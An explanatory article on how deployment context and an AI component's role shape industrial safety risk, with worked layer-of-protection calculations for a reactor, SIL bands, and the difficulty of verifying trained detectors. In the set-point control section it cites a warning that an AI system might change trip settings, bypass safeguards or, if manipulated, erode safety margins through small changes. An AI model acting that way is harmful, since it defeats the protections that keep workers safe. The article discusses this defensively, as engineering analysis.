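# How deployment context and the operator's role shape the safety risk of AI in industrial systems

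## What industrial AI does and how plants are kept safe

Industrial AI is the use of trained models in factories, process plants, warehouses, quarries and work vehicles, for tasks that range from drafting documents to driving machines. How much harm a model can do depends heavily on where a company uses it. For example, a camera model that detects people might count them in an office building for a manager's weekly report. If it misses one person in fifty, the report is off by two per cent and nobody is harmed. On a refuse lorry, the same model might monitor the area behind the vehicle and block the bin lift while anyone stands there. If it misses one person in fifty there, that person may be under the lift. The AI component (the trained model and the software that feeds it data and passes on its output) is the same in both cases, but the deployment context (the task, plant, connected equipment,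 workflow, people and safeguards) is different.

Both uses are realistic. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists bin lifts of this kind among the systems already in use in Britain, and real-time tracking of building occupancy among the uses firms plan next.

### Hazard, risk and the usual safeguards

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' glossary, *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (1992), defines a hazard as a physical situation that could injure people or damage property or the environment. By that definition, the moving bin lift and a tank of toxic liquid are hazards, but a trained model is not. According to the glossary, even a large release creates no risk of injury if nobody is within its range, so the risk from chemicals also depends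 on circumstances.

Risk brings in likelihood. CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the United States, defines it by both the likelihood of an incident and the size of the loss, and gives a simplified form:

Risk = frequency × consequence

If a plant has one release a year and each release kills one person, the risk is one death a year. If a release happens once in a hundred years and kills ten people, the risk is 0.1 deaths a year. The IChemE glossary defines "risk" as likelihood alone, so someone who calls a site "low risk" may mean only that an accident is rare, however bad it would be. Comparing two deployments requires both frequency and severity, because moving the camera model from the office to the lorry changes how much harm an error does but not how often errors happen.

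A plant normally has several measures to keep a hazard from becoming an accident. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an equipment maker's guide, describes them as a series of layers. For a fuel tank filling from a pipeline, they act roughly as follows.

1. Process control. A level gauge and a controller keep the tank within its normal range.
2. Alarm and operator response. The level passes a high mark, an alarm sounds, and the operator stops the transfer. (The operator is the person who runs, supervises or works beside the equipment, as distinct from the company that owns it.)
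3. Automatic trip. At a higher mark a sensor, a logic unit and a valve shut off the flow without waiting for anyone.
4. Relief or barrier. If fuel escapes all the same, a bund, i.e. a wall around the tank, holds it. On a pressure vessel a relief valve vents the contents before the shell bursts.
5. Emergency response. Evacuation and firefighting limit the harm.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes a trip from an interlock. A trip detects that a process has left its safe limits and brings it back to a safe state. An interlock prevents a control action that might create a hazard. The camera on the refuse lorry works as an interlock.

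A safeguard, in the strict sense, is a measure that can stop a hazardous event by itself. Two devices that rely on the same gauge are therefore not two safeguards, because both fail if the gauge sticks. Under the HSE guidance, designers should consider whether safeguards share sensors, wiring, power supplies or even maintenance procedures. After the explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, investigators reported a problem with the tank level monitoring. PSLG's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which a joint group of regulators and industry drew up in response, calls for enough independence between the systems to shut off the flow in time, and warns against claiming high reliability for several human interventions in a row. If one trained model supplies both the operator's display and the automatic trip, they are not independent either,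 because a single error can make both fail.

### Probability of failure on demand and safety integrity levels

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. A safeguard with a value of 0.01 fails one time in a hundred. If the tank's level control fails once in ten years and the only backup is a trip with that value, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. Layer of protection analysis extends this multiplication to a chain of safeguards.

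A screening table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives typical values of 0.1 for ordinary process control and 0.01 for a relief valve. For an operator who must act on an alarm, the assumed value in the HSE guidance is 0.1 in a well-designed system. It can be reduced to 0.01, but no lower, if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work.

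These figures are averages over time. As HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains, a safeguard that sits idle can develop a dangerous fault that nobody notices, and the chance of such a fault grows until a test reveals it and somebody repairs it. For a simple device with one channel, the average is roughly

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T the time between tests. A device that develops such a fault once in fifty years, with a test every year, has an average of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing it every two years instead doubles the figure.

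The international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry companion IEC 61511 divide the reliability required of automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below follow the table that PR electronics, an instrument maker, reproduces from IEC 61511. Bell, an HSE specialist who chaired an international working group on functional safety, gives the same bands for failure on demand.

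| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Failures when called on | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

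The HSE guidance sets the boundary between low and high demand at once a year. A tank trip may wait years for its first real demand, but an interlock on a bin lift may have to act every day, so the last column applies to the interlock. The loosest limit in that column, for SIL 1, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If someone steps into the danger zone once in each eight-hour shift, a model that misses one person in fifty fails about once in 400 working hours, which is 250 times as often as SIL 1 allows. A real system examines many video frames in succession and may do much better than this rough estimate, but the gap gives an idea of how far ordinary accuracy figures are from safety figures.

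Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below the SIL scale. Engineers call them "sub-SIL" or "non-SIL", and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets out the standard of management inspectors should expect for them. According to the PSLG report, such a system can still count as a layer of protection.

Besides setting a number for each SIL, the standard sets requirements for fault tolerance in the hardware and for the methods engineers use to develop the software. Bell explains that these requirements address different kinds of fault. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, and a duplicate part helps because two are unlikely to fail together. Systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification, are in both copies from the start, so the same conditions make both fail. A trained model's errors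 are systematic, so a model that misses a half-hidden worker in a picture will generally miss the worker again if it is run on the same picture.

### Four levels of AI role

AI components also vary in how much they can do on their own. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes four levels.

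At the lowest level, information, the AI component supplies data or insight and people interpret it. For example, a language model can find plant documents in response to an operator's question. At the advice level, the AI component suggests an action or a conclusion, which a person has to review and actively accept. A maintenance model might, for instance, propose replacing a pump bearing before it fails. At the limited control level, the AI component acts without prior approval, but within a narrow bound. It might adjust the flow through a pipe up to a preset limit, while an operator keeps some oversight and can veto the change. At the full autonomy level, it plans and carries out complex sequences of actions that affect several connected systems, as a vehicle does when it chooses its own route to carry material around a site.

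The camera model can operate at three of these levels. It provides information when it counts people, advice when it highlights an intruder for a security guard, and limited control when it blocks the bin lift. Adelard notes that real systems do not always fit one level, for example when a single model performs several functions.

A system at a higher level of autonomy is not necessarily more dangerous. Adelard points out that an information system may leave out a critical fact, which is much harder to notice than a wrong one, and that the operator may lack the time or knowledge to catch errors, particularly where the company bought the system to employ less skilled staff. By contrast, an autonomous robot in an enclosed space may be acceptable because nothing it can do there causes harm. However, more autonomy makes behaviour harder to analyse because the range of possible action sequences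 grows quickly. Adelard therefore recommends that any framework for assuring AI start with the levels up to limited control.

### What British firms report using

The study by Chambers and colleagues at HSE gives some idea of which of these roles AI already fills. HSE staff entered examples they knew of into a database, and from August to November 2024 the team ran an anonymous online survey with seven free-text questions, shared mainly through LinkedIn. After removing 47 entries that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wishes for the future, the team had 247 uses from 14 sectors. The survey supplied 150, leaving about 97 from HSE staff.

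Health and safety management was the largest named category, with 25.9% of uses. Control of plant or equipment followed with 21.0%, then occupational monitoring (e.g. cameras that check for protective equipment, or systems that detect tired drivers) with 16.2%, and maintenance with 3.6%. The remaining 82 uses, a third of the total, were classed as "Other", partly because of the sorting method. A language-processing model matched each description to the closest category definition, or to "Other" if the similarity was below a set threshold. The researchers checked 100 entries and found that 84% were sorted correctly. Most of the errors were descriptions of several uses that the model had left out of their proper category, so the shares of the named categories are probably somewhat low.

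In a more detailed classification, automatic writing of health and safety documents accounted for 25.1% of all uses. One firm that drafts safety documents with GPT-4 said that managers review every document and that it keeps the tool away from high-risk operations. Respondents also reported using generative AI to help with hazard and operability studies, in which engineers search a process design for ways it can go wrong. An omission in such a study can leave a plant without a safeguard it needs, so AI can create a safety risk even when it doesn't control machinery.

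Respondents named many risks involving people, including over-reliance on the AI, loss of skill, stress from constant monitoring, and alarms so frequent that operators stop heeding them. They also named wrong safety assessments, unsafe encounters with robots and vehicles, cyberattack, poor training data, opaque decisions, and odd behaviour in situations outside the training data. The paper groups these risks but does not count how often each was mentioned, so readers cannot tell which worries were common. As countermeasures, respondents mentioned human approval of safety-critical outputs, parallel safety systems without AI, and automatic shutdown on error.

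For computer vision, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "Don't know". Chambers and colleagues suggest that firms buy finished camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. A firm that does not know this can hardly ask its supplier what conditions the model was trained for. However, the figure is weak because it represents perhaps half a dozen answers. Computer vision made up 10.1% of the uses, about 25 entries, and some of the "Don't know" answers may have come from HSE staff describing systems that belonged to others.

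The survey is also limited because its respondents were self-selected and described their own systems, and the researchers had no time to pilot the questions. The researchers call the result indicative and say it does not represent all the industries HSE regulates. The survey is good evidence that British firms already use AI to control equipment as well as to write documents, but it is not a reliable measure of how common either use is.

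### Three views of where the risk lies

Suppose the camera on the refuse lorry misses a worker and the lift comes down. People who assess industrial AI would locate that risk in different places, and they would ask a company for different evidence before it switched the system on. One view puts the risk in the model, so the company must prove the model through its training data, its accuracy and its behaviour in rain or poor light. Another puts it in the function and its safeguards. On this view, every detector misses sometimes, and the fault is that one miss could bring the lift down with no pressure-sensitive edge or second sensor to stop it. *Painting the AI Risk Picture*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, starts from a similar idea, arguing that AI risks arise from how a particular system integrates and uses the technology. The third view covers the whole work system, including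 what the crew believed the camera would do, whether they had stopped looking behind the lorry because of it, how much time the round allowed them, and who was supposed to clean the lens.

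## One model in five roles: a worked risk calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can show how the risk changes when a company moves a model from one job to another. Several chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, and CCPS published the first textbook in 2001. Engineers have likely carried out several million of these analyses since then, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell were also the textbook's principal authors.

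Each analysis covers one cause and one consequence, e.g. a cooling failure that ends in a burst vessel. The formula is

F = f × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

where F is the number of accidents a year, f is the number of times a year that the initiating event (the fault that starts the sequence) happens, and each P is the probability of failure on demand of one safeguard. The engineer compares F with a target that the company has set for accidents of that severity. If F is too high, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

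In the formula, f is the only frequency, and every other term is a probability. An AI model's errors can be of either kind. If a model misses 5% of upsets, that is a probability of failure, which multiplies f, whereas a dangerous command every two years is a frequency, which adds to f.

### What counts as a safeguard

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, a safeguard must be specific to the hazard, independent of the cause and of the other safeguards, dependable enough to cut the risk at least tenfold, and auditable. It must also be complete, which Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, sums up as "detect – think – do". Chambers notes that companies often claim credit for detection alone. By this test, a model that recognises an upset is only the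 first part of a safeguard, because somebody or something still has to close the valve.

The failure figure has to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working. In company studies that Bridges and colleagues cite, relief valves themselves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02, but the chance that someone had left a nearby block valve shut was about 0.01 to 0.04. They assign a failure probability of 0.01 to a relief valve on its own and 0.1 to one with block valves, unless the site has audit results or extra equipment to justify a lower figure. For an AI trip, the figure would also have to cover the data feed, the computer and the switch that takes the model offline.

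Two limits are particularly important for AI, and the first concerns the operator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that needs an operator's response as a low-integrity function if it reduces risk by a factor of ten or less, meaning that it fails at least one time in ten. A company that claims more has to treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) let a LOPA credit the operator's response with a probability of failure no lower than 0.1, and they give no credit if the estimate is worse. They accept 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can act without help, and can see whether the action worked.

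The second limit applies to automatic functions without a SIL. An assessor would not normally credit them with better than 0.1, because HSE guidance places them below SIL 1. The consultancy Kenexis, citing IEC 61511, gives the same limit for a plant's ordinary control system when it serves as a safeguard.

### A reactor without AI

The following illustrative example uses round numbers of the kind engineers use in LOPA and does not describe a real plant.

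A reactor makes a chemical by a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. This is a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel. The cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Three safeguards stand in the way:

- an alarm with an operator who stops the feed (fails 0.1 of the time);
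- an automatic trip with its own sensor (0.01);
- a relief valve without block valves (0.01).

The vessel therefore bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in a million years.

In a batch process, a loss of cooling might be dangerous for only two hours of an eight-hour batch. Reducing the first figure to reflect this is justified only if the operators check the cooling before each dangerous phase. Otherwise, Bridges and colleagues warn, a pump may fail earlier without anyone noticing, and the operators would find out only when the runaway began.

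Now suppose the company buys a model that looks for early signs of lost cooling in the plant's temperatures, flows and pressures. It misses 5% of upsets and gives 24 false alarms a year. Since the cooling fails only once in ten years, there are about 240 false alarms for every real failure. The company could use the model in five ways, with these results:

| Role of the model | Initiating events a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Burst vessels a year |
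|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1. Information in a maintenance report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2. Advice, replacing the alarm | 0.1 | 0.145 (model and operator together) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3. Automatic trip, at its measured miss rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3. Automatic trip, at the credit an assessor would allow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
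| 4. Control of the set point, operator still alert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4. Control of the set point, operator only watching | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5. Control inside hard limits, operator still alert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5. Control inside hard limits, operator only watching | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

### Information and advice

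In the first role, the model's findings go into a monthly report for the maintenance department. Nothing in the chain from cooling failure to burst vessel depends on the report, so the calculated risk is the same as without AI. The model also can't be counted as a protection layer, because the Purdue University slides exclude preventive maintenance. If the report helps the department replace worn pumps in time, there will be fewer cooling failures. Halving them would halve the risk, but the company would need several years of records to show the reduction. Cooling failures could also become more frequent if the department relied on the report and inspected the pumps less often.

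In the second role the model replaces the alarm, and the operator acts on its advice. This safeguard can fail in two ways. The model misses 5% of upsets, and in the other 95% the operator still fails one time in ten:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

The increase is modest because the operator was already the weaker part. Even a perfect model would only bring the figure back to 0.1. However, an assessor who followed the rule of Bridges and colleagues would give no credit for a response that fails more than one time in ten. Only the trip and the relief valve would then count as safeguards, and the result would be 10⁻⁵, ten times the original figure.

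This calculation leaves out the 24 false alarms a year, because a false alarm neither starts a runaway nor causes one to be missed directly. Their effect depends on the operator. If 240 false alarms for every real one led the operator to ignore 30% of the real ones, the combined figure would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, and the vessel would burst 3.35 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. A model that warned much earlier than the old alarm might make the operator more reliable, because people make fewer mistakes when they have more time.

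A cautious company might keep the old alarm and add the AI advice beside it. If these were two independent safeguards, the result would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.145 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.45 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times lower than for the plant without AI. But the same operator responds to both, and an operator who is away from the desk, overloaded or convinced that the reactor is fine will fail to act on either warning. The two together therefore still count as 0.1, and the result is 10⁻⁶.

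A second operator doesn't solve this if both work on the same shift, because Bridges and colleagues allow a work group to appear only once in a scenario. Chambers reports that HSE also refuses credit if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, uses a valve that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands on their time. The old alarm is still worth keeping because it covers the upsets that the model misses.

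### Automatic trip

In the third role, the model replaces the old trip and shuts down the reactor itself. Its miss rate is 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the trip, so the risk rises fivefold to 5 × 10⁻⁶. In the advice role, the same miss rate raised the risk by less than half. The increase is larger here because the model has replaced a much more reliable device.

An assessor would probably not accept 0.05 either. The figure is in the SIL 1 band, but a good score on past upsets doesn't meet the standard's other requirements. Without a SIL, the calculation uses 0.1 for the trip, and the result is 10⁻⁵. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) also uses 0.1 for an AI self-check on a factory vehicle, but allows 0.01 for a separate laser-based system.

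Each false alarm now shuts the reactor down. Bridges and colleagues point out that unnecessary shutdowns add risk as well as expense, since accidents can happen during the restart. The example has no figure for that hazard, but with 24 extra restarts a year, the total risk would double from 5 × 10⁻⁶ if just one restart in about five million burst the vessel. Raising the model's alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would generally also make the model miss more real upsets.

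Accuracy matters far more in this role than in the advice role. If a change in the plant raised the miss rate from 5% to 20%, the result for the trip would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the result for advice from 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The result for the maintenance report would not change.

### Control of the set point

In the fourth role the old alarm, trip and relief valve all stay in place, and the company lets the model choose the reactor's set point, the temperature that the control system tries to hold. Suppose that once every two years the model picks a value at which the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove. The safeguards then face 0.1 cooling failures and 0.5 bad commands a year:

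(0.1 + 0.5) × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 6 × 10⁻⁶

The 5% miss rate no longer enters the calculation, because the model is now a possible cause of the accident rather than a means of detecting it. HSE guidance likewise treats control system failure as part of the initiating event, and it treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel. A company that had tested only how well the model detects upsets would have no evidence about how many bad commands it gives a year, which is the figure that matters here.

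A supplier also couldn't solve the problem by promising that bad commands will be extremely rare. Kenexis explains that IEC 61511 does not let a company assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system. At that limit, the result would be (0.1 + 0.09) × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. To claim a lower failure rate, the company would have to build and manage the controller as a safety system.

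The operator's role also changes from running the reactor to watching the model run it, and the operator may be slower to notice or understand a problem. If the operator fails half the time, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the original risk. The bad commands account for a factor of six and the weaker response for a factor of five. Both the 0.5 and the rate of bad commands are assumptions made for this example.

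These calculations assume that the model cannot interfere with the safeguards. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that risk comes from the authority a company gives an AI system rather than from its capability, and that such a system should never be able to change trip settings or bypass safeguards. In the reactor example, if each bad command also raised the temperature at which the trip acts, the trip would give no protection against that command. Even with an alert operator, those commands alone would burst the vessel 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, 500 times the original figure.

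### Control inside hard limits

In the fifth role the model still chooses the set point, but a separate, much simpler limiter blocks any value outside a fixed range. Engineers have shown that the reactor is safe throughout that range as long as the cooling works. The model may produce as many bad commands as before, but none of them can start a runaway, so the initiating events fall back to 0.1 a year and the result to 10⁻⁶. That is slightly lower than for advice, although the model has more autonomy. The limiter doesn't have to be perfect, because letting through one bad command in a hundred would add only 0.005 initiating events a year and raise the total by 5%.

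The hard part is showing that the range is safe. A temperature that is harmless when the cooling system is clean may be too high once deposits build up in the pipes. A series of commands can also be dangerous even if each one is acceptable alone, and Koelemij warns that a manipulated system could erode a plant's safety margin through small, plausible changes. The proof therefore has to cover how high the set point may go, how fast it may move, and how often.

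Hard limits do not keep the operator alert. If the operator has become a passive observer and still fails to respond half the time, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. In this case the model has caused no upsets and the cooling fails as often as before, but the operator is less likely to respond when it does.

### What the calculation leaves out

These results are too uncertain to be read as predictions. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty of a typical input at a factor of ten either way, and consider calculated frequencies below 10⁻⁴ a year meaningless. Every total in the table is below that threshold. Their example is nuclear power, where licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per thousand reactor-years. Three of the eight are unpublished events that readers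 cannot check, but the five published ones still give a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

They advise trusting comparisons between designs rather than the numbers themselves. That works fairly well for the reactor, because some of the errors cancel out. If the relief valve is ten times worse than assumed, every result in the table rises tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The cooling failure rate also cancels out in most comparisons, but not for control of the set point, because 0.5 bad commands a year would matter much less on a plant that already lost its cooling every year. The gap between 1 and 1.45 is too small to mean anything, but the thirtyfold gap is large enough to take seriously if the two assumptions behind it are roughly right.

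The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the AI trip read the same temperature sensor, which is stuck 1% of the time. If cooling fails while the sensor is stuck, only the relief valve remains. This adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year, which triples the result for the trip from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Poor maintenance or training can also weaken several safeguards at once. The model's errors may not be independent of the operators' errors either. Its 5% error rate is an average over many upsets, and it might catch every sudden pump failure but miss every slow blockage. If operators also find slow blockages hardest to recognise, multiplying the two failure rates underestimates the risk.

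Finally, the example covers one accident on one reactor. It leaves out the harm bad advice could do when the plant is running normally, such as leading an operator to stop a pump that another unit needs. It also assumes the engineers have judged the consequence correctly. Bridges and colleagues believe that before the Buncefield explosion, few analysts would have expected anything worse than a pool fire from an overfilled petrol tank. They think analysts would have dismissed the safeguards engineers now consider necessary as excessive.

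## The view that the model itself must be proven

The reactor calculation relied on an assumed 5% miss rate for the model. People who think the risk lies in the model would ask how the company knows that figure and whether it will still be true next month. The strictest of them hold that a part should not perform a safety function if nobody can specify or verify its behaviour, regardless of the system around it.

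Proponents of this view have in mind something like a relief valve, which has a stated opening pressure. An engineer can calculate from its spring why it opens at that pressure, and a technician can test it on a bench. Nobody can tell which of a part's outputs are failures without a statement of what the part should do. If nobody can verify the part, its failure probability is unknown, and so is any accident frequency that depends on it. Adding safeguards only partly solves the problem, because the company has to know how often the model fails before it can decide how good the other safeguards must be. The company could assume that the model always fails, but then it couldn't credit the model with reducing risk and would have no safety reason to install it.

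### Why trained models are hard to verify

The programmer of an ordinary safety trip might write one line that closes a valve above 180 °C, and a reviewer can check that line. A trained model has no such line defining what a person looks like. Its behaviour comes from its training data, which take the place of a written specification. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich point out the paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and is hard to test for the same reason.

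A model can score well overall and still fit the data badly. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. By the usual measures, a straight line fits all four equally well. On a graph, only one looks like a line with ordinary scatter. Another is a curve, another is a perfect line with one stray point, and in the last a single point determines the slope. An engineer who saw only the measures would accept all four fits. A graph exposes the problem when there are two variables, but a camera image has millions of values, too many to plot this way.

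Small changes in the input can also flip the output. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between "person" and "no person", and two pictures that look the same to a human can fall on opposite sides of it. An ordinary trip also has a boundary, but it is known to lie at 180 °C. Braband and Schäbe add that if a model gets one example near the boundary wrong, it will probably get a whole group of similar cases wrong. They therefore want developers either to reach 100% correct classification on the training data or to be able to calculate the error probability well.

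Updates are a further difficulty, because retraining can change all of a model's internal weights at once. A new version that recognises kneeling workers might miss some workers in yellow coats whom the old version recognised. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, cites research in which changing only the order of the training examples changed a network's decisions. A retrained model is therefore more like a new part than a repaired one. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body, warns that a component that keeps learning in service can change its behaviour without a planned update.

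Finally, many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, such as 0.98 for "no person". This score does not reliably mean a 2% chance of a miss, so it can't be put directly into a risk calculation. Training pushes the scores to separate the training examples, not to match how often the model is right. Out of a hundred pictures with a score of 0.98, the model may be wrong about two or about twenty, and a picture unlike anything in the training data can still score highly. Developers can correct the scores against test results, but the correction is only reliable for pictures like those in the tests.

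### How IEC 61508 has treated AI

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard behind the SIL table, lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "NR", not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, quote this entry.

Specialists disagree about how much this rules out. Lundteigen concludes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, because a trained model can hardly meet the standard's criteria for a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. But the same text explains "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, which a developer may still use with a justification, so the entry itself is not a ban.

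Braband and Schäbe think the entry doesn't apply to a camera model that stays fixed after training. The standard's explanatory part describes AI that predicts and corrects faults in the control system, and the next entry in the table covers systems that reconfigure themselves while running. A fixed camera model does neither. They propose to treat the model's errors as random and give it a share of the dangerous failures that the SIL allows. If a function may fail dangerously 10⁻⁶ times an hour and the hardware accounts for half of that, the model may account for the other half.

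This is compatible with the earlier point that a model's errors are systematic. The model's response to each picture is fixed, but the pictures it receives depend partly on chance, so its failures can look random over many demands. The failure rate then depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the model. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial, and that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

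A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, divides AI into three technology classes. The classes come from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, in which class I is AI that existing safety methods can handle, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. The draft standard covers class I on its own and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs the software.

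In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues described the additional document as still under development and not yet usable. That month, its part with worked examples was at the ISO/IEC committee draft stage. The new edition of the standard will formally include AI, but it leaves the method of proof for class II to this unfinished document.

### How many trials are enough

If inspecting a model can't prove it, testing is the obvious alternative. Suppose a model misses a fraction p of the people it should detect. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

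(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials without a miss would be less than 5%. The same reasoning applies to failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials.

| Claim to support | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per demand | 30 trials |
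| 0.01 per demand | 300 trials |
| 0.001 per demand | 3,000 trials |
| 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |

The last row is the loosest limit for SIL 4, for which Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours. They say that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors must also analyse the model.

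A single miss raises the number of trials needed to support a claimed miss rate of 0.01 from 300 to about 470. Even a model with a true miss rate of 0.005, half the claimed rate, would complete 300 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a model much better than the target, or many more trials.

What counts as a trial also matters. For the camera on the refuse lorry, a trial is one person stepping behind the vehicle, so 3,000 video frames of the same person in the same coat are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. For the reactor, a trial is a loss of cooling, which happens once in ten years, so one plant would need 3,000 years to record 300 real ones. The company would have to use simulated upsets and show that they resemble real ones.

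A large fleet collects hours faster. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests that a device needs 30 million hours of use, across at least ten different applications, to count as proven in use. A thousand units would reach that in 3.4 years. But Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the earlier data. If the supplier retrains its model every three months, a thousand units collect only about 2.2 million hours on each version. With no failures, that supports a claimed failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

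### Detecting people beside a robot arm

Kurzidem and colleagues show what such evidence involves for a real function. A robot arm stands in a production hall where workers walk freely and automated vehicles carry goods. It must stop when a person comes near but keep working when a vehicle does. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth, and publicly available object detection models identify people and vehicles. A conventional motion detector without AI serves as a fallback.

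The team began with the operating domain, the conditions in which the component is designed to work. It covers lighting, dust, temperature, the background, possible obstructions and the people. One entry, for example, limits walking speed to 1.6 metres a second. The developers use each entry to decide what pictures to collect. When the team finds in testing that an unlisted condition matters, it adds that condition to the domain and collects more data.

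The test set had 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labeled people, and the model missed 1,897 of them, about 25%. The researchers had deliberately included hard cases, such as workers hidden behind objects or fully covered by clothing, so the miss rate on an ordinary shift is probably lower. Their target was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour.

They then calculate that combining frames could close the gap. If the arm stops whenever the model detects a person in any of nine consecutive frames, the chance of missing the person in all nine is

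0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

which is below the target. The paper states the condition for this clearly: the nine frames must be statistically independent. They usually aren't. At 25 frames a second, nine frames last about a third of a second, and a worker who is tying a shoelace in the first frame is still tying it in the ninth. Suppose one approach in a hundred is by someone in a position the model never recognises. The miss rate per approach then cannot fall below 0.01, however many frames the system combines.

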